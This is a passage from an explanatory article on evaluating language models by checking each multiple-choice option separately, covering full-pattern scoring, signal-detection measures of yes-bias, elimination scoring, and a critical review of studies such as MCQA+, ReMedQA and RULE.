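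The last strategy works only if the model's earlier answers are in its context, and checking each option in a separate conversation removes them. A model that guesses in each conversation, saying yes with probability p, answers all four checks correctly with probability $p(1-p)^3$. This is highest when p is 1/4, where it is 10.5%, less than half the best score from blind guessing when the checks share a conversation.

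### Why averages mislead

Take a model with an acceptance rate of 0.95 and a rejection rate of 0.80. Its mean accuracy is about 84%, which sounds respectable. If its errors are independent of one another, its full-pattern rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.80^3 \approx 0.49$$

But errors may not be independent, and the same two rates can occur with very different full-pattern rates. On 100 questions, this model rejects 5 keys and accepts 60 distractors, for a total of 65 errors. If each error falls on a different question, only 35 questions have a perfect pattern. If the model instead accepts all three distractors on 20 questions, and the 5 rejected keys belong to those same questions, the other 80 have a perfect pattern. The full-pattern rate can therefore be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.80, so researchers should report it directly.

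*Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum* (Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) applied 41 scoring rules from the literature to the same dental students' exam answers. The data included 828 answers to questions with five or six statements, each of which the student had to mark as true or false. On average, students judged 86.1% of the statements correctly, but they got every statement in a question right only 51.2% of the time. The pass mark was 60%, so the average score was above it if each statement earned credit separately, and below it if a question earned credit only when every statement was right.

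Independent errors would have produced a full-pattern rate between 41% and 47% in the dental data, so the students' errors were somewhat clustered. The biology students' errors in the previous section were clustered too. Given their acceptance and rejection rates, independent errors would have produced a full-pattern rate of about 26%, but the actual rate was 36%. We would expect clustering when some questions are harder than others and some students know less, but it is hard to predict how much errors will cluster for a new model or benchmark.

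Language models show a similar difference on questions with several correct options. In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 such questions. The best model, OpenAI's o3, selected exactly the right set of options on only 41.8% of questions. On average, 87.5% of the options it selected were correct, and it found 81.2% of the correct ones. Most models selected too few options.

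Some of this difficulty came from not being told how many options to select. Across three models, providing that number raised the share of exactly right answers from 33.0% to 54.0%. Fresh-context checks that hide the other options also leave out that number, so they should give a lower full-pattern rate than checks that show all the options, even if the model's knowledge is the same.

### Separating ability from yes-bias

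A model can fail checks because it can't distinguish right options from wrong ones, or because it answers yes too often. Accuracy doesn't show which problem a model has. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test in which models decide whether to use a software tool. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracies (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma seldom used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

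Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, provides a way to separate the two. It assumes that each option produces some amount of evidence that it is correct, and that the model says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Keys produce more evidence than distractors on average, but both vary, so the two bell curves overlap. Let H be the acceptance rate and F the share of distractors the model accepts, which is one minus the rejection rate. Then

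$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

where z is the inverse normal function. It converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

The first quantity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for a model that can't tell keys from distractors, however often it says yes. The second, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c means the model leans towards yes, and a positive c means it leans towards no.

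For the model with acceptance 0.95 and rejection 0.80, H is 0.95 and F is 0.20. Their z values are 1.64 and −0.84, so d′ is about 2.5 and c is about −0.4. The model separates keys from distractors well but is clearly biased toward answering yes. For comparison, *Prevalence of neuromyths among psychology students* reports an average d′ of 0.99 for psychology students who judged true and false statements about the brain, and 0.74 for trainee teachers.

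Changing only the threshold has a large effect on the other scores. All three models below have the same d′ of about 2.5:

| Acceptance | Rejection | c | Mean accuracy | Full pattern, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.4 | 84% | 49% |
| 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 | 89% | 64% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.4 | 91% | 69% |

A slight lean towards answering no gives the highest full-pattern rate, because each question has three distractors to reject and only one key to accept. A researcher comparing the first and last models by this rate might conclude that the last one reasons better, when it is only less likely to say yes.

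The theory also predicts that a model with a d′ of 2.5 should pick the key on an ordinary four-option question about 90% of the time, if it always picks the option with the most evidence. So a model could pick the key 90% of the time and get the full pattern 49% of the time without any change in how it judges the options. About half of that gap comes from the model's yes-bias, and the rest from the fact that ranking four options is easier than judging each one against a fixed threshold. A gap between picks and patterns is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model reached its picks by a shortcut. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, used the same conversion in reverse and found that a Mistral model's 94.5% accuracy on four-option trivia questions corresponds to a d′ of 2.85.

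If a model accepts every key, z(H) is infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) handles such cases with a "log-linear" correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of yes answers and 1 to each total, so that 100 out of 100 becomes 100.5 out of 101.

A more serious problem is that the simple formulas assume the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli tested this on three small models, using the probability a model gave to its own answer as the evidence, and found that the curve for correct answers was wider in every condition. If the same holds for per-option checks, d′ will shift when the threshold moves, even though the model's ability hasn't changed. It is therefore safest to compare d′ between models with similar values of c.

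The threshold also depends on the prompt. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* measured how well models refuse unsafe requests while answering safe ones. It found that the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, affected c more than d′. A yes-bias measured with one wording may therefore shrink or disappear with another. The cause of the bias also can't be determined from c alone because, as Dong and colleagues note, c includes any preference for the word "yes" or "no" itself.

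### Requiring every version to be right

All-or-nothing scoring also works when the tester varies the whole question instead of checking each option. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models about 3,150 four-option medical questions, each in seven versions. Besides the original, one version moved the correct answer to position D, one removed the option letters, and one replaced the letters with Roman numerals. Another asked for the three incorrect options, and another replaced the correct answer with "None of the provided options". The last removed the options and asked for a free-text answer, which a second model matched to one of the original options.

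Their first measure, ReAcc, is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven versions. The second, ReCon, is the share on which it gives the same answer in all seven, right or wrong. ReAcc corresponds to the full-pattern rate and ReCon to agreement, although the model does not judge options one at a time in any version. The last column below leaves out the "None of the provided options" version.

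| Model | Average accuracy | ReAcc | ReCon | ReAcc without "None" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% | 68.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 35.8% | 39.8% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.1% | 8.9% | 17.3% | 19.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 52.1% | 3.3% | 6.2% | 24.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B have almost the same average accuracy, but their ReAcc scores differ by 8.5 points. For GPT-5-mini, ReCon is only about five points above ReAcc, so the model seldom gave the same wrong answer in every version. When it was wrong in one version, it usually gave a different answer in another.

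A model's ReAcc can't be higher than its lowest score on any version of the questions. GPT-5-mini got 64.1% of questions right in the "None" version and at least 80% in every other, so the "None" version alone capped its ReAcc at 64.1%. Without that version, Gemini 2.5 Flash overtakes GPT-OSS-120B, and MedGemma overtakes Llama 3 8B. Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that medical training brings no gain in reliability, but without the "None" version, all three medical models had a higher ReAcc than the general models they were based on. Their conclusion therefore depends on whether recognising that the right answer is missing should count as part of the same skill.

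The version that asks for the three incorrect options is closest to per-option checking. GPT-5-mini scored almost the same on it as on the original (90.1% against 90.6%), but Llama 3 8B scored much lower (31.2% against 65.6%). Random guessing scores 25% on both versions, because choosing three incorrect options out of four also identifies the correct one.

Some of the inconsistency may be random. Cocchieri and colleagues ran each version once and limited how long the reasoning models could think, so the results don't show how often a model would change its answer to an identical prompt. Matching free-text answers also added some errors, although human reviewers agreed with 95.5% of the matches they inspected.

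### Giving points for eliminated distractors

Unlike full-pattern scoring, elimination scoring gives credit for partial knowledge. Education researchers proposed it in the 1950s. The model lists the options it judges to be wrong, and its score is the fraction of distractors it eliminates, or 0 if it eliminates the key. Suppose a model can rule out B and D on the box question but can't distinguish between A and C. It scores 2/3 if it eliminates only B and D. If it also eliminates A or C at random, it is equally likely to score 1 or 0, which averages 1/2.

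Blind guessing still earns points on average under this rule. Eliminating two of four options at random leaves the key in place half the time, so the average score is 1/3, compared with 1/4 for guessing on an ordinary question. A stricter variant gives 1/3 of a point for each distractor eliminated and subtracts a full point for eliminating the key, so blind guesses average zero.

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compared both rules with ordinary scoring and four other schemes that tested abilities such as abstaining when unsure or correcting a wrong answer. It evaluated 31 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. Three models did not finish every scheme on SuperGPQA. The prompts explained the scoring rule, so a model could adjust how many options it eliminated.

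On ARC, the models' ranking by elimination score had a correlation of 0.80 with their ordinary ranking. Rewording the ordinary prompt gave a correlation of 0.93, and shuffling the options gave 0.96, so elimination changed the ranking more than these small prompt changes did. The table shows some models' ranks under ordinary and elimination scoring.

| Model | ARC | MMLU | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
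| GPT-5 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 3 → 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 → 18 | 5 → 11 | 15 → 19 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 16 → 22 | 17 → 22 | 8 → 13 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 → 14 | 24 → 18 | 22 → 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27 → 31 | 26 → 31 | 27 → 29 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's fall in rank on ARC exaggerates its decline, because small differences in ordinary scores changed a model's rank by many places. Under ordinary scoring, it tied for first with 98.1%, while the model in 18th place had 96.2%. Under elimination scoring, it earned 90.4%, while Gemini 3 Flash came first with 98.2%. Elimination scoring therefore produced wider gaps between strong models whose ordinary scores were nearly equal.

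A model can lose points by eliminating keys or by leaving in distractors that it would never have picked, and the elimination score doesn't distinguish between the two. The second problem was severe for Llama 3.1 70B, which eliminated fewer options than any other model on ARC and MMLU. It picked the key on 88.5% of ARC questions but had an elimination score of 14.2%. In signal detection terms, such a model may have a very high threshold for eliminating options without being much worse at telling keys from distractors.

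Readers also can't work out the full-pattern rate from the elimination score. On a four-option question, the model gets full marks only if it eliminates all three wrong options and keeps the correct one. Otherwise it gets at most 2/3. If all the ARC questions had four options, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average of 90.4% could correspond to a full-pattern rate anywhere from 71% to 90%.

*Check The Scoreboard* also used elimination to test consistency, by checking whether a model eliminated the option it picked on the ordinary question. Within a model family, larger models and those with a reasoning mode generally contradicted themselves less. The test is lenient, since a model that eliminates nothing always passes. Per-option checks are stricter because the model has to answer yes or no for every option.

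## Models that accept wrong options they did not choose

Wang and colleagues asked seven models from 2022 to 2024 to say yes or no to each option, using questions that the models reliably answered correctly. They started with MMLU and MedMCQA questions that test knowledge rather than reasoning, which excluded subjects like mathematics. They showed each question with its options in every order and kept only the questions that a model got right every time. Four options have 24 orders, so a model that guesses or prefers the letter A has almost no chance of passing this filter.

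They then wrote a true-or-false question for each option. These are the results when the prompt contained no solved examples:

| Model | MMLU: keys accepted | MMLU: distractors rejected | MedMCQA: keys accepted | MedMCQA: distractors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 73.0% | 88.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.6% | 65.9% | 89.0% | 72.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.6% | 68.5% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
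| Mixtral 8×7B | 90.7% | 58.8% | 83.2% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.2% | 41.7% | 92.3% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.3% | 43.7% | 92.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.3% | 52.5% | 70.5% | 55.8% |

Every model was worse at rejecting wrong options than at accepting correct ones. On MMLU, the two Llama 3 models rejected fewer than half of the wrong options, which is worse than random guessing between "correct" and "incorrect".

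Wang and colleagues don't report how often a model judged every option in a question correctly, but the rejection rates put an upper limit on that figure. GPT-4o accepted 27% of the MMLU distractors, so it accepted at least one distractor on at least 27% of the questions. For Llama 3 70B, the minimum is 58% of the questions that it had answered correctly in all 24 orders. If errors were independent, GPT-4o would judge every option correctly on about 37% of questions, and Llama 3 70B on about 7%.

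Adding solved examples to the prompt did not fix this. Wang and colleagues repeated the checks with two examples, one for a correct option and one for an incorrect option. No model's rejection rate changed by more than 5.5 percentage points, and GPT-4o's rate on MMLU fell from 73.0% to 70.2%.

### How much of this is yes-bias

The signal detection measures from the previous section show that the models differ less in ability than their rejection rates suggest. These values come from the MMLU columns of the table:

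| Model | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.27 | −0.52 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.70 | −1.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.64 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.34 | −0.83 |

GPT-4o is better than Llama 3 70B at telling correct options from distractors. Both models are biased towards answering yes, but Llama's bias is about twice as large. With GPT-4o's threshold for answering yes, Llama would have rejected about 63% of distractors instead of 41.7%. By this estimate, the difference in thresholds accounts for roughly two thirds of the 31-point gap between their rejection rates.

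Rejection rates are misleading on their own. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B have nearly the same d′, although GPT-3.5's rejection rate for distractors was 27 percentage points higher. The two Llama 3 models are an even better example, because the larger one has a clearly higher d′ than the smaller one but rejected slightly fewer distractors.

These comparisons are rough, because d′ is less reliable when thresholds are this far apart. Wang and colleagues also don't say whether all the models were tested on the same filtered questions. If each model had its own set, GPT-4o's probably included harder questions, because it could answer more of those correctly whatever order the options were in.

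Yes-bias doesn't explain all the errors either. With a neutral threshold, GPT-4o would still have misjudged about 13% of the keys and 13% of the distractors, on questions where it picked the key every time. A model with its d′ of 2.27 would normally pick the key a little under 90% of the time. One possible reason for the gap is that all the options in some questions sound plausible. A model could then say yes to several options and still rank the key above the rest.

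### The least incorrect option

Wang and colleagues propose a similar explanation. They hypothesize that a model may choose the same option every time without treating it as the only correct one. On this view, the model ranks the options and picks the "least incorrect" one, but may still rate others as partly correct. They suspect this happens because training teaches models to choose the best option but not to rule out the others. The 2020 objection to softmax classifiers was much the same.

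The accepted distractors fit this hypothesis, but a model that answers yes too readily would also accept them. The four other tests that Wang and colleagues ran to support the hypothesis vary a lot in strength.

#### Confidence in wrong options

For the four open models, the study compared the probability of the word "yes" when the model accepted a key with the probability of "yes" for the most tempting distractor. For Llama 3 8B on MMLU, the averages were 16.4% for keys and 16.3% for distractors. For Llama 3 70B, they were 23.6% and 20.3%. Across models and benchmarks, the probability for the distractor was between 83.6% and 99.4% of the probability for the key.

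The printed formula for the distractors does not match this description. It reads

$$C_{\text{incorrect}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{z_{\text{no}} > z_{\text{yes}}} \frac{e^{z_{\text{no}}}}{\sum_t e^{z_t}}$$

where $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the model's raw scores for the two words, the fraction is the probability of "no", and M is the number of checks in the sum. This averages the probability of "no" over the checks where "no" beat "yes", so it measures how confidently the model rejects distractors. According to the text, the score should measure how confidently the model mistakes a distractor for a correct answer, which requires swapping "yes" and "no" throughout. The formula is probably a misprint, since the text is explicit, but if the researchers computed what they printed, the numbers don't support their conclusion.

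Even the version in the text is weak evidence. It only includes distractors that the model accepted, so it can't show how often the model accepts them. A general preference for "yes" would also raise both averages and push their ratio towards 100%. When Llama 3 8B accepted a key, it gave "yes" a probability of only 16.4% on average and "no" less, so more than two thirds of the probability went to other words. Guo and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, show why testers should find out what those words are before drawing strong conclusions from the remainder.

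#### Removing the correct option

A model that classifies every distractor as wrong should detect when the key is missing. Wang and colleagues tested this in two ways, again using questions that the models had answered correctly in every order of the options. In one test, they replaced the key with "None of the above", making that the correct answer. Without solved examples, GPT-4o chose it on 60.3% of the MMLU questions and GPT-4o mini on 43.6%. The other five models chose it on 17.2% to 24.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so they had some preference for wrong options.

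GPT-4o's result is consistent with its per-option checks. If it chose "None of the above" exactly when it rejected all three distractors, it would score about 39% if its errors were independent, and at most 73% in any case. But a bias against the phrase itself also seems to contribute. When the prompt included examples in which "None of the above" was correct, GPT-3.5's score on MMLU rose from 23.7% to 48.5%. Adding examples to the true-or-false prompt hardly changed its rejection rate (68.5% to 68.9%). The examples presumably taught GPT-3.5 that "None of the above" could be the answer, without making it better at judging distractors.

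In the other test, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option with meaningless text and told the model that it could reply "no answer" if no option was correct. The open models had trouble following this instruction, so there are results only for GPT-4o, which replied "no answer" on 59.5% of the MMLU questions, and GPT-4o mini, which did so on 32.8%. Both did better when "None of the above" was one of the options and the prompt contained examples (68.6% and 50.6%). Wang and colleagues take the remaining answers as a sign that the models don't fully recognise wrong options as wrong. That is plausible for some of them, but a model might also assume that an exam question has an answer and choose the closest option.

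Other tests also show that models often do badly when the correct answer is missing from the options. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, found that the scores of 28 models on MMLU dropped by 30% to 50% when "none of the above" was correct. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that eleven models gave a false answer to between 12% and 97.5% of questions whose answer was missing, although the instructions allowed them to answer "none".

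#### Selecting every correct option

Wang and colleagues then switched to questions that the models had got wrong. They asked each model to select every option it considered correct, and counted how often it selected the key and how often it selected the distractor it had originally picked. When a model selected more than one option, it included the key in 78.9% to 94.2% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that models recognise the key as correct, but as less correct than the distractor they picked.

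Their own figures contradict the second half of this conclusion for most of the models. A model that considers its original pick more correct than the key should select that pick at least as often as the key. Llama 2 13B included the key in 92.5% of its MMLU selections but its original pick in only 67.5%. Across seven models and two benchmarks, the key appeared more often than the original pick in nine of 14 comparisons. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini followed the expected order on both benchmarks. For the others, a fixed ranking of the options can't explain the results, and asking a different question seems to have changed which option looked best.

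The first half of the conclusion is stronger, though it needs a baseline. A model that selects two of four options at random includes the correct answer half the time, and one that selects all four always includes it. Wang and colleagues don't report how many options the models selected, so we can't tell how far 80% or 90% exceeds chance. Asking the models for every correct option may also have encouraged them to select several.

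#### Replacing the tempting distractor

Wang and colleagues asked the same failed questions again after replacing the distractor that the model had picked with meaningless text. The models then picked the key on 30.9% to 58.0% of the questions. Random guessing among the three remaining real options would be right 33% of the time, so the lowest result, from Llama 3 8B on MedMCQA, shows no useful knowledge of the key. Llama 2 13B's 58.0% on MMLU suggests that the key was often its second choice.

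This supports the idea that models rank options, but not the claim that they consider several correct. A student who firmly believes a wrong answer would also have to choose again if the teacher crossed it out, and might well choose the right one. The true-or-false results remain the best evidence for the hypothesis because only those tests let the model reject each option without choosing another.

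### Whether the models could reason first

Wang and colleagues don't say whether the models could write out their reasoning before answering yes or no, though in the confidence test the models evidently could not, since the researchers read the probability of "yes" or "no" directly. This matters because a model that has to answer at once can't compare an option with an answer it has worked out, and a familiar-sounding distractor may be enough to get a "yes".

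Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o behaves very differently when it reasons in its reply. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, turned 300 grade-school mathematics problems and 300 logic puzzles into true-or-false questions, with one version asking about the right answer and another about a wrong answer. The models explained their reasoning, though sometimes only after giving the answer.

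| Model | Mathematics: right answer accepted | Mathematics: wrong answer rejected | Puzzles: right answer accepted | Puzzles: wrong answer rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.00% | 97.33% | 67.67% | 97.00% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.67% | 96.67% | 16.33% | 92.67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.67% | 86.33% | 77.33% | 88.00% |
| Gemma 7B | 98.33% | 10.00% | 99.33% | 19.00% |

GPT-4o tends to answer no here, with a c of about +0.2 on the mathematics problems and +0.7 on the puzzles, compared with −0.5 in Wang and colleagues' MMLU test. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B also rejected wrong answers more reliably than they accepted right ones. These models therefore don't always have a bias towards yes.

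The two studies differ in their wrong answers as well as in reasoning. The wrong answers to the mathematics problems were random numbers with as many digits as the right answer, which are much easier to reject than a distractor that an examiner wrote to be tempting. A model can also reject a wrong answer to a calculation despite reasoning badly. Suppose it works out 52 when the right answer is 48, and the question proposes 73. The model correctly says no, because 73 isn't 52. When Song and colleagues graded the reasoning by hand on puzzles with a wrong proposed answer, they found that GPT-4o's final reply was right 97.00% of the time, but all its reasoning steps were right only 68.33% of the time. When a model calculates first, a correct "no" is thus weaker evidence of good reasoning than a correct "yes".

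### A benchmark built from the checks

Wang and colleagues combined their tests into an extended benchmark called MCQA+. It presents each multiple-choice question in six forms:

- the original question
- the question with its options reordered
- true-or-false questions about the key
- true-or-false questions about the distractors
- the question with "None of the above" in place of the key
- the question with no correct option, where the model should reply "no answer"

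The score is the average accuracy over the six forms. A harder version leaves out the original question and the checks on keys. A cheaper version, MCQA+ (×1), samples one form for each question, so it costs no more to run than the original benchmark. These are the results on MMLU, this time without filtering out the questions that models got wrong:

| Model | Original | MCQA+ | Harder version | MCQA+ (×1) |
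|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.4% | 80.7% | 73.1% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.0% | 70.9% | 63.0% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.9% | 60.2% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 56.8% | 40.5% | 58.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 72.7% | 46.1% | 21.2% | 45.3% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 71.2% | 58.6% | 43.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.0% | 63.2% | 57.8% | 64.0% |

GPT-4o loses less than two points on MCQA+, while Llama 3 70B loses almost 19. GPT-3.5 has the lowest score on the original questions but rises to third place on both MCQA+ and its harder version.

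The printed scores can't all be the averages that Wang and colleagues describe. If MCQA+ averages six forms and the harder version averages four of them, subtracting the total for the four from the total for the six gives the total for the other two. For GPT-4o, six times 80.7 minus four times 73.1 is 191.8. The original question accounts for 82.4 of that, so GPT-4o would have had to accept 109.4% of the keys. Five of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark have this problem, and the differences are far too large for rounding to explain. The researchers may have weighted the forms differently from how they describe, so small differences between the scores are weak evidence.

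The harder version also has a design flaw. It keeps the true-or-false questions about distractors but drops the ones about keys, so the correct answer to every remaining true-or-false question is "no". A model that always answered "no" would get full marks on that part, and training could raise a model's score just by making it answer "no" more often. Full MCQA+ guards against this by including both kinds of question, but it averages them with four other tasks, so a reader can't recover the acceptance and rejection rates from the overall score.

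### What newer experiments add

No one appears to have published a direct repeat of Wang and colleagues' test with the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), follow-up prompts challenge the model's answer with "You are wrong!" or ask how confident it is. In *Who Should Verify?* (2026), models review another model's answer to an MMLU question, along with its justification. Despite their similar-sounding titles, neither paper tests models on the options that nobody picked.

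The closest newer test is part of ESTBOOK, a collection of 10,576 questions from five exams, including the SAT, GRE and TOEFL. In *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding*, Tang, Sundar and colleagues (2025) showed wrong options with a rationale to models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and asked them to accept or reject each option. They report that GPT-5 and Claude did notably worse at this than their ability to solve the exam questions would suggest, and that performance dropped severely when a wrong option was partly true. In calculation questions, models often accepted the result of an intermediate step as the final answer.

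This suggests that models newer than those of 2024 still accept wrong options, but it can't show how common the problem is in an ordinary per-option check. The rationale gives the model an argument for the wrong option, so the test also measures how easily a bad argument persuades the model. Because the models saw only wrong options, there is no acceptance rate for correct options, so d′ and c can't be calculated.

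The ReMedQA and SATA-BENCH results described earlier suggest that some newer models are less likely to accept wrong options, at least on some tasks. However, models in both benchmarks saw all the options together, so they could compare them.

Three recent models did worse on true-or-false questions than on ordinary multiple choice when tested on Scrum, a method for organising software teams. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on 32 questions in each of three formats. They averaged about 94.5% on questions with one correct option, 88.2% on questions with several, and 87.5% on true-or-false questions, even though a guess is more likely to be right on a true-or-false question.

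That is weak evidence about per-option checks because each format had different questions. One question is worth about three percentage points in a set of 32, so two or three awkward questions could produce a seven-point gap. Some of the true-or-false questions were awkward. For example, all three models accepted the statement that the Product Backlog (the team's list of planned work) "might commit to a Product Goal". The answer key marks it false because the commitment is mandatory, so a model that knows the rule can still fail the question over the word "might".

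Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, avoided this problem by rewriting the same questions in different formats. They turned each of 11,842 items from six benchmarks into multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended versions, with three wordings of each. A true-or-false version stated one of the original options as a claim. They counted an item as solved in a format if the model got at least two of the three wordings right.

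GLM4-9B, a small open model, solved 47.7% of the items as multiple choice and 62.6% as true-or-false. After a simple correction for guessing, the scores are at least 30% for multiple choice and about 25% for true-or-false. The model solved 76.7% of the items in at least one format but only 12.1% in all four (multiple choice, true-or-false, fill-in and open-ended). A larger version, GLM4-32B, solved 26.0% in all four. Some of the inconsistency comes from the rewriting, since human reviewers judged that only 91.7% of the sampled versions preserved the intended answer. Most of it probably comes from the fill-in and open-ended versions, which GLM4-9B solved only about a quarter of the time.

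When Liu and colleagues trained GLM4-9B on extra multiple-choice questions, its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.2%, but its true-or-false accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.5%. Training on all four formats raised true-or-false accuracy to 77.5% and multiple-choice accuracy to 52.7%. Liu and colleagues don't report results separately for true and false claims, so some of the true-or-false improvement could come from a change in the model's bias towards answering "true" or "false" rather than from better judgement. Still, training on multiple-choice questions barely improved the model's ability to judge one option at a time, as we would expect if Wang and colleagues are right that models learn to choose the best option without learning to rule out the others.

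## Asking why a wrong option is wrong

A model can correctly reject a wrong option for a bad reason. Suppose it misreads the premises of the box question and treats box X as heavy. It will then reject option C ("every heavy box in the room is red") because X isn't red. The model passes the check despite this error, which a tester would notice only by asking for the reason.

Luck is also a bigger problem with yes-or-no questions, since a blind guess is right half the time. Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, had Llama 2 7B reason through yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a benchmark whose questions require several facts. The model got 59% right, but GPT-4, which had the relevant facts in its prompt, judged the reasoning valid for only 19% of those correct answers. Guessing could explain much of this. A model that knows 18%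 of the answers and guesses the rest would also score about 59%, and about 70% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses.

Correct multiple-choice answers also often come from flawed reasoning, at least in small models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters and found flawed reasoning behind 51.4% of their correct answers on ARC. That figure depends on a strict threshold. Language models scored each reasoning step from 0 to 1, and a solution counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8, so one wrong step out of four was enough.

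### How RULE asks for reasons

Kawabata and Sugawara (2023), in *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension*, built a test of reasons that nobody has to grade by hand. Their dataset, RULE, uses questions from ReClor, a collection of logical reading questions from graduate admission exams. In one passage, Trisha argues that families are failing at their job and should return to traditional values, and Jerod replies that families are good enough as they are. The question asks what the two disagree about. These are three of the options, with the reasons that crowdworkers wrote for them in shortened form:

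| Whether the family is... | Reason |
|---|---|
| adequate as it is (key) | Trisha thinks families used to be better, while Jerod thinks they are good now. |
| no longer traditional | Trisha and Jerod agree about this, so it isn't what the argument is about. |
| valued by most people | The argument doesn't mention this. |

Kawabata and Sugawara built the dataset in four steps:

1. Crowdworkers who had passed two qualifying tests wrote a sentence for every option of 1,200 questions, explaining why it was right or wrong. This produced 4,800 reasons.
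2. A different worker saw each reason beside the four options and had to match it to the right one. The 3,828 reasons that passed were specific enough to fit only one option.
3. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, wrote a subquestion for each option, asking why it was right or wrong. The possible answers were the four reasons for that question's options. If one reason had failed the matching test, "None of the above choices" replaced it.
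4. Three workers tried each of the resulting 3,824 subquestions. Kawabata and Sugawara kept those that at least two workers answered correctly. They also kept those where all three chose "None of the above choices", and made that the correct answer.

The finished dataset has 943 main questions and 3,003 subquestions. Of the subquestions, 785 ask why the key is right and 2,218 ask why a distractor is wrong.

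Each RULE subquestion asks the model to choose among four reasons, so it is related to the yes-or-no check but is not a version of it. The wording also reveals whether the option is right or wrong, so a model can do well on the subquestions even if it would have accepted the same distractors when asked whether each option is correct.

### What the models of 2023 could explain

The table shows results for some of the models and for people. The last column is the share of main questions they answered correctly along with all the subquestions. For most of the models, the prompt included five solved ReClor questions. Flan-UL2's prompt included none, and DeBERTa-v3 was instead trained on ReClor.

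| | Main question | Reasons for the key | Reasons against distractors | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 80.3% | 90.0% | 49.4% | 17.7% |
| InstructGPT | 71.8% | 88.4% | 57.1% | 18.2% |
| Flan-UL2 | 56.2% | 84.5% | 59.1% | 14.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.9% | 83.6% | 45.4% | 9.0% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 66.0% | 56.1% | 25.0% | 2.4% |
| People | 91.5% | 93.0% | 78.9% | 52.9% |

The best model scores were 90.0% on reasons for the correct option, 59.1% on reasons against wrong options and 18.2% on everything, each from a different model. Llama 2 70B came within three points of people on reasons for the correct option, but no model came close to people on reasons against wrong options. Adding solved RULE subquestions to the prompt helped a little, raising InstructGPT to 63.0% on reasons against wrong options and 23.1% on everything.

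In the most extreme case, DeBERTa-v3 answered two thirds of the main questions correctly but did no better than random guessing on the reasons why distractors were wrong. InstructGPT did much better on the reasons, but it was no better at them when it had answered the main question correctly. Its accuracy was 65.3% on all subquestions and 64.1% on those belonging to main questions it got right.

Part of the gap between scores on keys and distractors comes from the test's design. Usually one of the four reasons supports an option and the other three are objections. A model asked why the key is right can look for the only supportive reason, but a model asked why a distractor is wrong has to choose among three objections. A model that could only tell support from objection would score 100% on the key and 33% on the distractors. However, people face the same imbalance, and their scores differ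 by only 14 points, compared with 31 for InstructGPT and 41 for Llama 2 70B.

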